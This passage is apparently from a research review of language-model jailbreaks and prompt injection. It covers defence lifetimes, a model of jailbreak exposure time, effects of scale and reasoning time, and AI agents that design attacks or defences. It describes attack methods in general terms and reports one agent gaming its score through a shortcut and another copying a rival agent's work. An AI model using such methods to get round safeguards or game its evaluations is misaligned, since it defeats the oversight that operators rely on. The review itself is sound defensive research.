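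Zou and colleagues also suspected that automated attacks would be faster and more effective than human ones. For two years people did better, as the 2025 contest showed. In 2026, attacks that people had written almost never worked on recent Gemini models, while groups of AI agents still found new attacks. What Zou and colleagues expected may therefore be happening late. They had in mind a search over tokens, but the programs now gaining on people are language models that write ordinary prose.

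They also guessed that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers had helped their suffixes transfer, and they proposed testing this by training similar copies of other companies' models. Their paper contains an early sign that they were right. Suffixes developed on Llama models trained on Claude's answers did better on closed models, on average, than suffixes developed on the other source models they tried. Angell and colleagues found the same kind of effect in 2025.

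Zou and colleagues acknowledged that attacks succeeded less often against newer models, which counted against a repeat of the image-classifier record. They thought Vicuna's resemblance to the older ChatGPT might explain this. The trend has continued in some companies' models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though experts with extra access still jailbroke Sol.

Jain and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with five open questions instead of predictions. Later work answers some of them.

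| Question in 2023 | Answer by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a company use a defence without harming ordinary service? | Largely yes. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, though its wider safety margin for cybersecurity blocks far more harmless requests. |
| Do attacks tuned on one system work on another whose parameters are secret? | Sometimes. Attack pages tuned on one web agent mostly worked on two others with the same defences, but attacks built on open chat models do poorly against the best closed ones. |
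| Can researchers find a cheap form of adversarial training that works? | Not yet. Circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign failed against adaptive attacks, and people got past latent adversarial training. |
| Can anyone prove how much computing an attack must use? | Still open for deployed chat systems. |
| Will much better text search appear? | Partly. AI agents have improved it a great deal, but the best versions still need the target's weights. |

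Jain and colleagues also thought that filters might keep working. Their perplexity filter does little against attacks written in readable prose, but filters that judge meaning have lasted better when a company trains them at large scale and keeps improving them.

They considered their question about text search the most important. New search methods have brought attackers who hold a model's weights closer to the position of someone attacking an image classifier, but have helped attackers without the weights much less.

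### Published defences and maintained systems

The image record consists mostly of defences that stayed the same after publication, so the fair comparison is with published language-model defences, which were broken at a similar pace. The image defences lasted between two and 14 months, excluding those broken before their conference, and the language-model defences lasted between one and 20 months.

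These periods mostly reflect when a capable team took an interest. For a deployed system, a better measure is how many hours experts need to break it. By that measure, the UK's AISI found a large improvement between two leading systems in its tests for biological misuse. Davies says attackers and defenders develop together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. Anthropic says that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry.

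If every safeguard eventually fails, the useful question about a maintained system is how much of the time a working jailbreak exists. Suppose an attacker needs F days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, the operator needs D days to learn of it, and the repair takes R days. The share of time during which a jailbreak works is

(D + R) / (F + D + R)

The table uses invented figures.

| | Operator takes 5 days to notice and 14 to repair | Operator takes 1 day to notice and 3 to repair |
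|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs 2 days | 90% | 67% |
| Attacker needs 60 days | 24% | 6% |

Faster repair reduces the exposed time by about a quarter when jailbreaks take two days to find, and by about three quarters when they take 60 days. Stronger filters and faster repairs therefore make each other more valuable. The calculation assumes a single attacker and repairs that work. With many attackers, somebody finds the next jailbreak sooner, and the operator takes longer to notice a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret.

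The image record can't supply figures for this calculation, because companies hardly ever used the published defences, let alone maintained them. It predicts fairly well that a new defence described in a paper will fail once a capable team attacks it. It also gives good reason to expect that attackers will eventually get past any particular version of a company's filter. It is little help in predicting how long the next version will hold or how much an attack on it will cost.

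### Larger models and longer reasoning

An operator could make attacks require more effort without designing a new defence if larger models, or models that reason for longer, were harder to fool.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were sometimes more robust, but not always. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more computing, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. The attacker also had an advantage at the sizes tested. When the defender put more computing into adversarial training, the attacker needed a proportionally smaller increase to succeed as often. In an invented example, the defender uses four times as much computing and the attacker needs only twice as much.

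The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Larger models needed fewer examples for adversarial training, though more computing, and afterwards they often resisted new kinds of attack better. If the trend continued, a large enough adversarially trained model would take more computing to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from a study of models far smaller than today's best.

Image researchers have seen a similar benefit from combining size with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2024 study that trained an image model with about a billion parameters on some five billion examples. The model labelled 71% of ImageNet pictures correctly under attacks limited to 4/255, more than ten percentage points above earlier work.

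The extra effort needed to attack a larger chat model depends heavily on the method. In the tests on Qwen2.5 models, larger size increased the effort needed for gradient search far more than for prewritten disguises. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the attacks' final success rates were similar across the three sizes. An attacker can avoid most of the extra effort by using prewritten disguises.

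Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and an operator can let them work for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer working made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack without any adversarial training. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where an attacker tried to make it answer 42 or add one to the right answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions.

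On many tasks like these, where the rules were clear, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some cases the success rate rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out what the attacker wanted.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with harmful requests. The attacking program often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't remove a loophole from it. This seriously limits longer reasoning as a defense against jailbreaks, where much of the dispute is about what the rules should forbid. It matters less for prompt injection, where the user's instructions are usually clear.

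Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places where forbidden content can appear. If each page of reasoning independently had a 1% chance of containing it, 50 pages would have about a 39% chance.

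The operator of a closed model can hide the model's reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Wu and Xiang warn that hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect a model, because attackers may still extract it or exploit a model that uses tools while it reasons.

Longer reasoning seems to improve robustness most in models that already resist attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, as it does after adversarial training. If so, longer reasoning can't replace a defence, though it can strengthen one that already exists.

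The results of a large public contest in 2025 were less encouraging. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the organisers found little connection between an agent's security and its size, general ability or reasoning time. The attacks caused a violation in 20% to 60% of cases with one query, and in nearly all cases within ten. Anthropic's models did best, including the small and older Claude 3.5 Haiku. The contest compared different companies' models, while the OpenAI experiments varied the reasoning time of the same models, so the results don't contradict each other. The contest suggests that differences in safety work matter more than differences in reasoning time.

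### AI agents on both sides

AI agents could change the pace more than size or reasoning, because they reduce the skilled work needed to break a defence. Carlini and colleagues measured how well agents break image-classifier defences. They searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code and got the code from 46 of them running, which gave 51 versions of real defences. Most of the other code they tried still didn't run after a few hours' work. They added 24 simplified defences from a course for beginners. Each agent received a defence's paper and code and had to write a program that produced altered images.

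The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises. Researchers had already published attacks on some of the real defences, but this probably didn't inflate the results much, because Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the attack paper hardly helped. They also caution that breaking their version of a defence doesn't prove that the original is broken.

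Those agents date from 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since, so the 37% probably understates what agents can do now. Even at that rate, agents can attack defences that academics would have ignored because breaking them wasn't worth a paper. Weak published defences may therefore fail sooner.

*Claudini* shows how far agents had come by 2026 in designing attack methods for language models. Two independent runs against OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier produced quite different methods, which succeeded on 75% and 80% of requests, so the result did not depend on one lucky discovery. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on a related task, which suggests that an attacker may not need a closed model for this work.

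The agents also needed supervision. One running GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut that scored well without producing a better attack. In another run, an agent noticed a rival agent on the same machines and began to copy its solutions, so the researchers stopped it and restarted from an earlier point. *Claudini* treats the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, and argues that any new defence should have to survive such an attack. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports that attack strategies an agent found at low cost worked across five model families.

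Operators of closed models have an advantage over outside attackers because the methods in *Claudini* need the target's weights, which only the operator has. A company can also test its safeguards with its strongest model before outsiders can use it. This access helps only if the company finds the attacks that outsiders will find, and OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6 Sol missed some. Publishers of open-weight models have no such advantage, because attackers can run the same agents on the same weights.

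Designers of defences can now also run adaptive tests with few queries. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduces a test in which a language model adapts prompt injections to each defence. Some of the ten defences it evaluated still gave protection, especially those that control the whole system instead of rewording prompts or filtering text. The attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague, probably because the assistant then had to decide more for itself.

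Agents can also improve defences directly. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a method that revises an assistant's safeguards based on the cases where they failed. The resulting defence beat four handcrafted ones against each of four fixed attacks, by margins far too large to be due to chance, and its designers report that it also held up against two adaptive attacks. A version that checked only the assistant's actions did worse against the adaptive attacks, perhaps because those attacks varied their wording or spread the harmful steps over time. The designers ran these attacks themselves, so outsiders may still find stronger ones.
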